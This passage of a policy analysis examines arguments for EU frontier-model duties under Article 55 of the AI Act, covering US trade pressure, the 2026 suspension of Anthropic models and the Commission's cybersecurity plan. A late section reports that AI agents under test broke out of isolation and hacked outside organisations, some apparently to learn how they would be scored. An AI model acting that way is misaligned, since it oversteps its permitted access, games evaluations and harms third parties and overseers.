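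Before the Code was finished, Nemitz and Oueslati warned that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". If officials need many signatures to show that the Code works, each company can threaten not to sign unless officials soften the text. Some American companies also showed support for the US government, which opposed European digital rules, by refusing to sign.

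The warning is plausible because the Commission wanted the signatures quickly and a refusal by Google or OpenAI would have embarrassed it. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that model makers had won "important concessions" in the Code. But his remark doesn't show that the threat of not signing produced any particular change, because concessions can have other causes, such as a good technical objection. Meta's early refusal is also weak evidence of bargaining, since a company that has already refused has less to offer in return for changes.

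As a remedy, Nemitz and Oueslati proposed that the Commission give the Code general validity, even in a stricter version and without the companies' signatures, so that its measures would be the official yardstick for every provider. This would have removed the companies' main threat, but also much of the appeal of a cooperative process. The Commission instead kept the Code voluntary and invited companies to sign.

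### Whether delay penalises companies that prepared

Caroli and Uuk opposed the two-year pause partly because it would have rewarded companies that had not prepared. Suppose two developers expect a rule to start in August. One spends €1 million getting ready, roughly The Future Society's estimate for a model at the compute threshold, and the other waits. If lawmakers then postpone the rule, the developer that waited has saved its money, and both have a reason to wait next time.

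If the advocates are right that the duties are light, the money lost through delay is a weak objection to it. A stronger objection is that after postponing a rule once, a regulator will find it harder to convince companies that the next deadline is firm.

This argument is stronger for the high-risk rules, where preparation can be a serious expense for a small firm. The AI Omnibus delayed those rules until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technopolis Group reports a concern that the delay prolongs uncertainty for businesses that have already begun to prepare. The timetable for makers of frontier models did not change, so they had less reason to complain about changing dates than a firm selling hiring software.

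Industry also appealed to certainty, but to argue for delay. De Champris said that the Code's late publication had left companies "in the dark" and that they needed more time. The advocates wanted a firm date, while the trade group wanted to know what the rules required before they took effect. A pause could help clarify the requirements if officials used the time to write better guidance, but it would make the next date less believable.

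### Companies that delay European releases

A company that dislikes the duties may also release its model elsewhere first. Euronews reports that global technology companies increasingly blame late or missing products on EU rules, including the Digital Markets Act (the EU's competition law for the largest platforms), the AI Act and data protection law.

The best evidence on how often this happens is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The researchers used public sources to study 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11 per cent came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7 per cent for the United Kingdom. tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*, a Croatian news report, gives more of the figures:

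- Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, a total that appears to combine the EU and the UK.
- Meta delayed or withheld 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.
- The web application for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late.

Figueiredo (2026) reported that data protection law was the main regulatory barrier and that the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could change this. Their data end in May 2026, before the Commission could impose fines, so the study can't show how companies behave once fines are a real threat. The study was also not formally peer reviewed, and public sources may be more reliable on the reasons companies gave than on their actual motives.

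The comparison with the UK gives the predictability argument some support. The UK and the EU have similar data protection law because the UK adopted the EU's version before it left. The researchers attribute the EU's higher rate of delay to more aggressive enforcement and to slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. If they are right about clarification, clear guidance can bring products to market sooner without a change in the law. But their point about enforcement is awkward for advocates who want the AI Office to use all its powers.

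In 2026, Apple withheld its new Siri AI from the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act's requirement that rival products be able to work with Apple's. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* reports that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. The Commission refused, and its spokesperson said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only". Europe had brought in nearly 27 per cent of Apple's sales the year before, so even a valuable market did not guarantee the release. But Apple could hold back one feature and still sell iPhones, while a company that sells access to a model would lose all of that model's European revenue by withholding it.

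Companies can also delay or limit access to their models for reasons unrelated to EU law. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners because it feared misuse, especially in cybercrime, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

If a company delays a model's release to fix a dangerous weakness, a safety advocate can see the delay as Article 55 working as intended. The bad outcome is that the company skips the fix and sells the model everywhere except the EU. Someone abroad could then use the model to attack a European hospital, and the AI Office would have little power over its maker. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases publicly may fall under the Act. That would narrow this gap in enforcement somewhat, though the Act's definition still excludes models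 used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to support the whole range of penalties, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Removal is the Commission's strongest sanction, but it would hurt Europeans too. If thousands of downstream firms have built products on a model, removing it would disrupt all of them. As Europe adopts foreign models more widely, their developers have more to lose by leaving, but officials also find it harder to order them out.

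### The Code as a global standard

Some supporters expect European rules to change what companies do elsewhere. According to *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the EU's market size and enforceable standards set norms that companies around the world must increasingly follow. For frontier models, this could happen in three ways.

A company might apply the same practices everywhere. This works well for testing, because a developer that has checked a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in France doesn't need to repeat the test for Brazil. Safeguards and release dates are easier to vary by country, as Apple's decision shows.

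Courts elsewhere might also treat the Code as a measure of reasonable care. Nemitz and Oueslati predict that American judges could find a company negligent for not implementing it, and even award punitive damages. They cite no case in which a judge has done so. A lawyer could point to the Code after an accident, but the company could answer that it followed a different but equally careful method.

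Finally, other governments might copy the rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety protocols, according to eTrade for all. It also uses a compute threshold. But leading developers had agreed to publish safety frameworks in Seoul in 2024, before either SB 53 or the Code existed, so the resemblance doesn't show that California copied Brussels. Chatham House calls the extent of such imitation in AI "hotly debated", but thinks the Code could still give other governments a useful example of how to write detailed rules.

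### Stability can protect a weak rule

Legal certainty is a reason to keep any rule, whatever it requires. If the Act had set the compute threshold ten times higher, or had asked for only a one-page safety statement, companies could have planned for that just as well. An advocate who relies on certainty alone has no answer to an official who offers a permanent but much weaker version of Article 55.

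Companies can also use the legal certainty argument to block improvements that advocates want. When the AI Office reviews the Code, which it must do at least every two years, a company could object to stricter tests because it has just built its procedures around the old ones. Since July 2026, companies can also defend the delay to the high-risk rules on the grounds that firms have now planned for the new dates.

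Advocates can reply that companies can prepare for change if they know when and how it will come. A review every two years is less disruptive than an unexpected pause a few weeks before a deadline. They can also argue that a vague rule is unpredictable even if nobody amends it. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, and a company gains more certainty from knowing what the AI Office will accept than from a promise never to change the word. This argument supports detailed rules, but those rules could still be lenient, so advocates have to justify strict rules by the harm they would prevent.

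## The argument from regulatory sovereignty against US pressure

In 2025 the US government also pressed the EU to change its digital rules, and some defenders of the frontier-model rules began to argue that Europe should not let another government decide its laws.

That argument depends on regulatory sovereignty, meaning that the EU decides which rules apply in its own market. Paula Pinho, the Commission's chief spokesperson, called this "the sovereign right of the EU and its member states", according to Bloomberg's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). Technological sovereignty, by contrast, means that the EU owns the models, chips and data centres it depends on. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes policies with that aim, including publicly backed AI "gigafactories" and proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies.

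The two kinds of sovereignty can lead to opposite conclusions about Article 55. Suppose Mistral trains a model above the compute threshold. An official who cares about regulatory sovereignty will want Mistral to test the model just as OpenAI must, because the EU made the rule for everyone who sells in its market. If the priority is technological sovereignty, the same official may want to exempt Mistral, because testing takes staff and time and few European companies could replace an American supplier. According to *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, the Commission came to see obligations on European developers as a strategic as well as an economic burden.

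The argument for keeping the duties goes like this:

1. The EU adopted the systemic-risk duties through its own democratic procedure.
2. The US government is pressing the EU to weaken them.
3. If the EU gives in, another government has in effect chosen the rules for the European market.
4. The EU should therefore keep the duties unless it has reasons of its own to change them.

The condition at the end limits the argument considerably, because a sovereign legislature can also repeal its laws. If the EU raised the compute threshold because Draghi had persuaded it to, that would not be a surrender to Washington. When European companies and the US government want the same change, it is hard to tell which of them persuaded the EU to make it. The second premise also needs checking, because much of the American pressure was about other laws.

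### What the US government asked for in 2025

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He also said he had not come to talk about AI safety, according to *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025), which lists the AI Act among the laws he criticised. The broadcaster VOA reported his complaints about the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation. Vance wanted Europe to regulate American technology companies less, and his main examples were laws on platforms and personal data.

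Ten days later President Trump signed a White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), announcing that the United States would impose tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that were "discriminatory" or "disproportionate" towards American companies. He told the US trade representative to decide whether to reopen investigations into the digital services taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. He also ordered an inquiry into European rules on content moderation.

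The memorandum does not mention AI models, but its criteria are broad enough to include them. Officials must consider any foreign regulation that could inhibit the growth of American companies, and any practice that could force a company to put its intellectual property at risk. A company could claim that its intellectual property was at risk if the AI Office asked to inspect a model's weights.

The model rules became a direct target in April, when the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the draft Code of Practice. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the Mission said the EU should not adopt the Code in its current form. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) adds that US officials found the Code excessively burdensome,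 had concerns about the AI Act as a whole, and offered their own technology experts to explain the objections. The letter is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials objected to the safety tests, the copyright measures or both.

Joel Kaplan of Meta had said at a Brussels event in February that the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would "make sure that they understand what we experience". His remarks show that at least one company was counting on help from its government, though they don't prove that Meta prompted the letter.

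The Commission said it would not back down, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. The next version of the Code, due on 2 May, came out on 10 July. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in the European Policy Centre brief *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, found that the drafters had made significant concessions, particularly in the last few months. They say the final text dropped whistleblower protection, although the Future of Life Institute's summary still includes some. The drafters kept external evaluation of new systemic-risk models but exempted those "similarly safe" to models that already comply. A Google executive had complained in February that third-party testing requirements went too far.

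The US government's influence on the Code is hard to separate from that of American companies. An EU official told Euronews in May that the companies were "very proactive" in the drafting and showed no sign of pulling back because of the change of administration. The drafters could therefore have made the same concessions without a letter from Washington.

On 25 August Trump threatened "substantial" extra tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, as well as restrictions on exports of American technology and chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*. He named digital taxes, digital services legislation and digital markets regulations, but also used the general words "Legislation, Rules, or Regulations". He did not single out the systemic-risk duties, which had begun to apply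 just over three weeks earlier. GMT8 Press' *The EU reiterates its right to set digital rules* (2025) reported that Pinho answered the next day that Europe's digital rules were not part of its trade agreement with the United States and that the two were "completely different issues".

Three months later the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus. PISM argues that the EU adopted it under American pressure, and links the tariff threats to European fears of a smaller US military presence. But it also traces the law to the Draghi report and mentions support from Poland and Denmark. The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules, while the April 2025 letter was mainly about frontier-model developers.

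### How defenders of the rules used the pressure

Legislators used the argument before the April letter. Fortune (2025) reported in March that members of the European Parliament who had helped shape the Act feared the EU would weaken it because of lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration. The week the letter became public, Euronews quoted a critic who said the Commission's "obsession" with simplification and competitiveness was "opening the door to aggressive Big Tech lobbying".

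In June, Nemitz and Oueslati also blamed American companies for weakening the Code. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for contributing to their brief of September 2025. They mention only once that the US administration "tried to influence" the Code, and spend far more space on the risks and on the weaknesses of the final text. They warn, for instance, that regulators may discover a dangerous new capability too late if companies send full reports only when they release a model. They treat American pressure as a reason to watch the drafting closely, but still justify the duties on safety grounds.

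Most of these critics blamed the companies at least as much as the US government. Complaints about lobbyists' access to officials apply equally to a French company that wants weaker rules. The sovereignty argument applies only to pressure from a foreign state, so it does little to protect the rules from European critics. An official who refuses a request because it came from Washington may still grant it when it comes from Mistral or Airbus.

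The Centre for Future Generations' *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* names digital sovereignty alongside safe governance as a focus of the AI team that became Arq, but does not specify which kind of sovereignty. This ambiguity can help a think tank appeal both to officials who want European data centres and to those who want strict testing. It becomes a problem when someone proposes to help European developers by exempting them from the tests.

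### The suspension of access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To block only those users, the company would have had to verify every user's nationality, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. Anthropic instead disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models available.

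The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported.

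Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". The EU was negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency when the order came, according to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026). French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said Europe could not rely on the goodwill of partners able to cut off access.

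The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collected proposals from researchers. Two members of the liberal group in the European Parliament made their own proposals in Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026).

| Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|
| Bart Groothuis, Dutch MEP | European language models and open-weight models |
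| Christophe Grudler, French MEP | Billions of euros for the European AI industry |
| Konrad Rieck, TU Berlin | Capable models that Europe develops and runs itself |
| Gitta Kutyniok, LMU Munich | Joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing |
| Matthias Hein, University of Tübingen | Several European providers |
| Paul Röttger, Oxford Internet Institute | Guaranteed access through contracts, tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats |

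These proposals all concern technological sovereignty or secure supply, and none would add to model makers' duties. Renew Europe had requested a parliamentary debate on technological sovereignty for 16 June. According to PISM, Parliament voted to adopt the AI Omnibus on the same day. Parliament could therefore worry about American power over technology and still relax part of the EU's AI law.

Von der Leyen was more conciliatory than Lecornu or the two MEPs. At the G7 summit in Évian on 15 June, she compared testing AI models before release with testing aircraft and medical devices (von der Leyen, *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa*, 2026). She asked the G7 countries to share information and have their independent evaluators work together. She also said that Europe wanted its own AI future, but "not in isolation". Two days later she told G7 leaders and technology executives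 that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

She did not use the summit to attack the American order. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported that the EU avoided making a fuss about it and pushed for closer cooperation. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. European governments would have joined as buyers asking for admission, and the United States would have decided which countries to trust.

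### Whether European rules help a buyer who can be cut off

The Commission can remove a model from the EU market but can't make a company supply one, so Article 55 wouldn't restore a German manufacturer's access to a model if an American export order cut it off.

The suspension also revealed a gap in the argument from market access. A company may follow EU law because it wants European customers, but it can't defy an order from its own government to keep them. Anthropic disabled the two models even for Americans, whom the order did not target, and no fine from the Commission could have changed that decision.

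The events gave Europe a reason to have its own evaluators. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and the Commission was still seven weeks away from having the enforcement powers to demand test results and examine the model itself. Küsters's *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5* points out that every leading model is vulnerable to jailbreaks to some extent, which makes it hard to judge from outside whether a particular jailbreak justifies a worldwide shutdown. A European evaluation would have given leaders more to negotiate with than the claims of the US government and the company, though it would not have restored access.

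Anthropic's own complaint also helps defenders of the EU rules. In criticising Washington, the company said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It was not recommending the AI Act, but the Act does set out in advance which companies have duties and lets a provider contest its classification. Anthropic, by contrast, received a letter on a Friday afternoon and had to act at once.

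Arthur Mensch supplied another argument, though he had signed the chief executives' request for a pause a year earlier. The G7 leaders and executives favoured common standards for developers of frontier models, but Mensch warned that "owning the standards and enforcing them" would let American companies make themselves unassailable in other countries. If he is right, Europe needs the expertise and legal authority to set and check its own standards. An advocate could apply that conclusion to Article 55, though Mensch did not.

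The proposals to build European models do less to support the rules. According to Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Mistral has "fallen far behind" in the past two years, and Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation it would need. A European company that did catch up would almost certainly train above the compute threshold. Governments that had spent public money to help it compete would have a strong reason to exempt it from the extra duties.

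Open-weight models, which Groothuis wants, make this conflict clearer. A company that has its own copy of a model's weights can keep using the model after the supplier's government orders a shutdown. But a regulator also can't recall the model if someone finds that it helps people make weapons. People worried about severe harm may therefore see the permanent copy as a greater danger than foreign control.

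European buyers might also turn to Chinese models. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the most capable of these can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls can't stop their supply. Buyers who switched suppliers in a hurry would have a greater need for someone to test their new models. The suspension therefore strengthened the case for supervising models in Europe, but it made a much stronger case for having more than one supplier.

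### The risk of trade retaliation

The advocates' estimates of compliance costs leave out possible US retaliation. If Washington added one percentage point to its tariffs on €100 billion of European goods, the extra tariffs would come to €1 billion, about a thousand times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a model at the threshold. The cost of retaliation would fall on exporters who have nothing to do with frontier models, so a rule that costs OpenAI little can still be expensive for Europe.

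The chip export restrictions Trump has threatened would also hurt Europe's plans for technological sovereignty. The AI gigafactories need advanced chips, and a European developer with too few chips can't train a competitor to Fable 5. An official could reasonably decide to concede on one set of rules to keep access to the chips.

Fines may be more likely than testing duties to provoke a US response. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple and Meta a total of €700 million in competition cases, and a spokesman for the US National Security Council called the decision "economic extortion". The systemic-risk duties carried no fines in their first year, so the US reaction during that year is a poor guide to how Washington would react to enforcement.

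Defenders of the rules can reply that a concession would invite more threats. If the EU dropped a safety duty to avoid a tariff, the US government would learn that threatening tariffs works against digital laws. This is plausible, but it does not settle whether a particular law is worth a trade dispute. For Article 55, that depends on how much severe harm the duties prevent, which the sovereignty argument does not address.

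The AI Office could lower the risk by asking companies to correct problems before it fines them. It would still receive reports on dangerous models, and many problems might be resolved without a fine. But if companies believed it would never fine an American developer, they could ignore the requests, leaving the EU with rules it could not enforce.

### Cooperation with the United States

Safety advocates also have reasons to avoid presenting Article 55 as resistance to the United States. The most capable models come mainly from American companies, so European evaluators need their cooperation. Governments that rely on American military protection may be reluctant to support a law that its defenders call a challenge to Washington. That description is also inaccurate, since Article 55's duties don't single out American companies.

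The American complaint has some basis, however. Trump's memorandum accuses foreign governments of exercising "extraterritorial authority" over American companies. The EU can answer that it regulates only models offered in its own market, but a company in San Francisco tests its models there, and some supporters of the Code hope it will change what companies do everywhere. When they present this influence as a benefit of the law, they weaken the claim that Europe is only regulating its own market.

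The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* describes a less confrontational approach. In December 2025, the German Marshall Fund organised a visit to Paris and Brussels by state legislators from both American parties. It found that children's safety and limits on high-risk AI were the clearest areas for transatlantic agreement. These are different from testing for biological weapons or loss of control, but the visit does show that American opposition to European rules comes mainly from the federal government and some companies.

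By summer 2026 the US federal government had moved closer to the EU's position. According to the news site To Manifesto, von der Leyen told the G7 that the US Secretary of Commerce was to lead voluntary controls on new models, and that the EU had similar goals backed by law. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that an American executive order allows the government to evaluate models for safety before release.

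If the EU and the US test for the same dangers, a company can ask why it should do the work twice. The EU could accept American test results and have its own evaluators work on questions the Americans had not examined. This would be awkward for anyone who had defended Article 55 mainly as a way to resist Washington, but safety advocates should welcome it, because tests in the country where most frontier models originate also protect Europeans.

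Europe would still have reasons to keep its own law. Companies can withdraw from voluntary controls, and a president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with the previous US reporting rules. American officials might also test mainly for threats to the United States. At a parliamentary hearing in July, the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to keep people and businesses safe "not only in the U.S. but also in Europe". The AI Office can ask for an answer on Europeans' behalf if the model is on sale in the EU.

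## The argument from cybersecurity, defence and preparedness

While digital regulation was losing political support in Brussels, security was gaining it, along with money. The EU adopted a preparedness strategy in March 2025, was bringing new cybersecurity laws into force and wanted to invest more in defence. This gave defenders of the frontier-model rules another argument:

1. The abilities that make a frontier model useful to people who protect computer systems also make it useful to attackers.
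2. These abilities appear first in a few models, mostly from companies outside the EU.
3. Article 55 requires those companies to test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.
4. The AI Office therefore learns early what the models can do, and European defenders can prepare.
5. The duties are therefore part of Europe's security infrastructure.

A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the supplier repair it, but it can also help a criminal break in and lock the patient records. If the model's maker discovers this ability in tests and tells the AI Office before release, hospitals could get a warning. The duty to protect the model from theft also matters, because a thief could remove its safeguards.

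This argument is closer to the advocates' original case than the arguments about trust or legal certainty, because the reason for the duties is still to prevent severe harm. It also doesn't depend on showing that the rules increase growth.

### What the EU's security policies contain

The European Commission published its *European Preparedness Union Strategy* on 26 March 2025 in response to Russia's war against Ukraine, the pandemic and climate disasters. The strategy takes an "all-hazards approach", which means planning for natural and human-made threats together. One of its 30 key actions is to write guidelines to help people manage on their own for at least 72 hours in a crisis.

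The strategy does not mention AI. The nearest it comes is a reference to "emerging disruptive technologies" as a subject for cooperation with NATO. The European Commission's *Annex to the Joint Communication on the European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) lists 63 actions with dates, and none of them names AI either. But advocates could still use several parts of the strategy:

- The Commission promised a comprehensive assessment of risks and threats, due in 2026, which could include harm from frontier models.
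- It promised "preparedness by design", which means checking how new laws and policies would affect security. A proposal to weaken Article 55 would presumably need such a check.
- It accepted that preparedness costs money, but argued that less disruption and better long-term competitiveness would outweigh the cost.

The last point suits an official told to consider growth. However, the strategy also promises to cut the administrative burden of preparedness, so an opponent of the duties could cite it too.

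The EU's cybersecurity laws are more relevant to AI, though they mostly regulate companies other than AI developers. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in 18 critical sectors, such as energy, transport and health, to manage their cybersecurity risks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act sets separate rules for finance. The Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply fully from 11 December 2027, requires makers of software and hardware to design their products securely and fix flaws. These laws protect systems from attack, and Article 55 of the AI Act also addresses the risk that criminals could use AI models to carry out attacks.

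Frontier-model rules and cybersecurity law could affect each other. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, notes that NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act require security measures "appropriate to the risk". If regulators expect companies to use AI against attackers who also have it, a hospital may need better defences to comply. Reliable information about what the newest models can do would help the hospital and its regulator decide which measures are appropriate.

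EU defence money mainly funds the development of technology. The Commission wants the European Innovation Council's investment fund to be able to invest in cyber and AI companies by the end of 2026, as part of €100 million for defence start-ups and growing firms. The money helps companies that make defensive tools, but does not pay anyone to supervise OpenAI or Google.

### What the advocates asked for

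The Centre for Future Generations had linked AI policy to resilience before the preparedness strategy came out. Its *Response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* answered a February 2025 call about Europe's long-term resilience. The Centre urged the EU to invest in enforcement and to refine laws such as the AI Act rather than abandon them in "moments of geopolitical turbulence". This was a reframing, since it defended an existing law on grounds of resilience, but it treated the Act alongside the EU's privacy and online-platform laws and made no particular case for Article 55.

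The Centre for Future Generations then tied AI safety to security spending. Its paper *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* is part of a project that recommends ten emerging technologies for the EU to invest in for its security, three of them in advanced AI. The paper says that Europe's economic strength and national security depend on using AI while guarding against its misuse.

In December 2025 the Centre and RAND Europe proposed their own preparedness plan in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025). The paper called for Europe to prepare for artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people. It used the language of preparedness for a risk that the Commission's strategy had left out. Max Reddel, who now runs Arq, was a co-author.

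The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* turned this into 20 policy options. The Centre started with more than 40 ideas and scored them for urgency, political prospects and difficulty. It also tested them against five possible futures, from slow progress to AI that fully automates its own development. It rated six options as very urgent:

- a single European capital market;
- AI experts in government at close to industry pay;
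- special zones for building data centres;
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure;
- research to make models harder to misuse;
- basic research on AI safety.

None of the six would impose a duty on model makers. The list of 20 includes streamlining EU digital regulation while keeping its protections and, as a long-term aim, promoting the Code of Practice as a global safety baseline. The Centre therefore used preparedness mainly to ask for new money and skills. Some of these would make Article 55 work better, since the AI Office needs experts, but the EU could fund all six without keeping its duties on model makers.

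Other advocates made the connection less fully. Uuk mentioned large-scale cyberattacks in his July 2026 article on the model rules. SaferAI and The Future Society worked on the Code, which treats help with cyberattacks as a systemic risk.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Europe's defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually strong in cybersecurity. This strength seems to come from its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complicated programs can also find their weaknesses. Mondaq reports claims that people without security training used the model to find flaws and build working attacks. Anthropic limited access to vetted partners through Project Glasswing.

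The launch alarmed European governments. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*, national governments and other EU institutions put growing pressure on the Commission to produce a strategy.

Mythos is good evidence that the same ability can serve both attackers and defenders. As Mondaq notes, the AI Act already referred to offensive cyber capabilities such as these, including finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had signed the Code, which calls for a report on a systemic-risk model before release. But in April the Commission could not yet demand access to a model or fine its maker, so the Mythos case did not test what the AI Office could do with its full powers.

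It did reveal a problem with treating the duties as help for defenders. The Code gives staged access as an example of a safety measure, and Mondaq presents Anthropic's user vetting as the kind of precaution the rules encourage. A company can therefore reduce the risk of misuse by keeping its model away from most people, including the staff who protect a European hospital. Giving the AI Office a full report on the model wouldn't let the hospital use the model to search its own systems for vulnerabilities. The EU was still negotiating access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, when the US government's order suspended the newer Mythos 5 in June.

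Access to a model would not by itself make defenders safe. The Commission says that AI's ability to find software flaws is improving faster than its ability to repair them, which favours attackers. Suppose a model finds 300 flaws in a week and the software supplier can repair 50. Even if the attacker and the supplier get the model on the same day, 250 flaws remain open, and the attacker may need only one. An early warning is therefore most useful when someone has the staff to repair the software before the model, or one like it, becomes widely available.

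### What the July 2026 Action Plan commits to

On 7 July 2026 the Commission responded with the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan names the AI Act's systemic-risk rules as one of the foundations of European cybersecurity and connects them to the preparedness strategy. It therefore made officially the link that the strategy had not made 15 months earlier. It contains nine key actions:

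| Key action | Due | Connection with the systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| A European capacity to evaluate AI models | 2027 | Supports compliance and informs the AI Office |
| A "Blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber abilities | End of 2026 | Suggests safeguards that model makers can use |
| A secure platform where defenders test AI tools | End of 2026 | None; it does not test compliance |
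| ENISA guidance on AI-powered attacks | From mid-2026 | None stated |
| Better handling of software flaws | From mid-2026 | None stated |
| A pilot campaign to secure important open-source software | End of 2026 | None stated |
| A competition to develop AI that helps repair flaws | End of 2026 | None stated |
| Computing power for testing and running cyber-defence models | No date | None stated |
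| Training for cybersecurity staff | End of 2026 | None stated |

The plan's reliance on these duties is clearest in evaluation. The Code requires makers of systemic-risk models to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, with some exceptions, and to send any resulting reports to the AI Office. The European Commission notes that most leading evaluators are outside the EU. It wants to set criteria for independent evaluators and pay for a European alternative that must cover cybersecurity and could also cover biology. Stephenson Harwood expects the Commission to depend less on companies' own documents once this capacity exists.

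The evaluation capacity will not certify models, and the plan describes it as a "European choice" for companies that need an outside evaluator. A company could presumably choose another evaluator. The AI Office could then still request access under its own powers in the Act, so advocates have good reason to insist on keeping those powers.

The Blueprint is meant to address the problem that Mythos exposed. It will set out which European organisations should get access to powerful cyber models, how to identify them and what security they need. It should also include steps for when a company or foreign government cuts off access. The Commission links this to Article 55's duty to reduce risk, since vetting users can help prevent misuse. But the Blueprint creates no new obligations, so a company that follows Article 55 could still refuse a European hospital access.

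The plan shows that the Commission now treats the systemic-risk rules as part of its security policy, but only two of the nine actions depend much on them. If lawmakers repealed Article 55, ENISA could still publish guidance, train staff and help repair open-source software.

The plan's most expensive goal, which is not among its nine actions, is for Europe to develop its own frontier models. The Commission says this would take "hundreds of billions of euro", much of it from private investors. Officials therefore have a security reason to build models as well as to supervise them.

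### When agents broke into other organisations

In July two American companies disclosed that AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations during tests. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations, days after OpenAI disclosed an attack on another company. On 31 July, the day of that report, the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor AI companies. The Commission's list of systemic risks included cyber offence and loss of control.

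OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find out how the evaluation would score them. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from each other.

These incidents strengthen the argument for security duties, because they show that a model can do harm while its maker is still testing it. They also show how the duties could fail, since a company can report an incident only after noticing it. According to OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, had noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July.

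Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. To learn whether a model can break into a network, an evaluator has to let it try, and if the test is badly isolated, the model can reach a real network. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 mainly protects the model from outsiders, but in the July incidents it was outsiders who needed protection from the model. If the AI Office asks for more tests, it should also ask how companies isolate them.

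The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, which suggests that the companies' own reports had left out information it wanted.

### Whether the Act covers models inside a company

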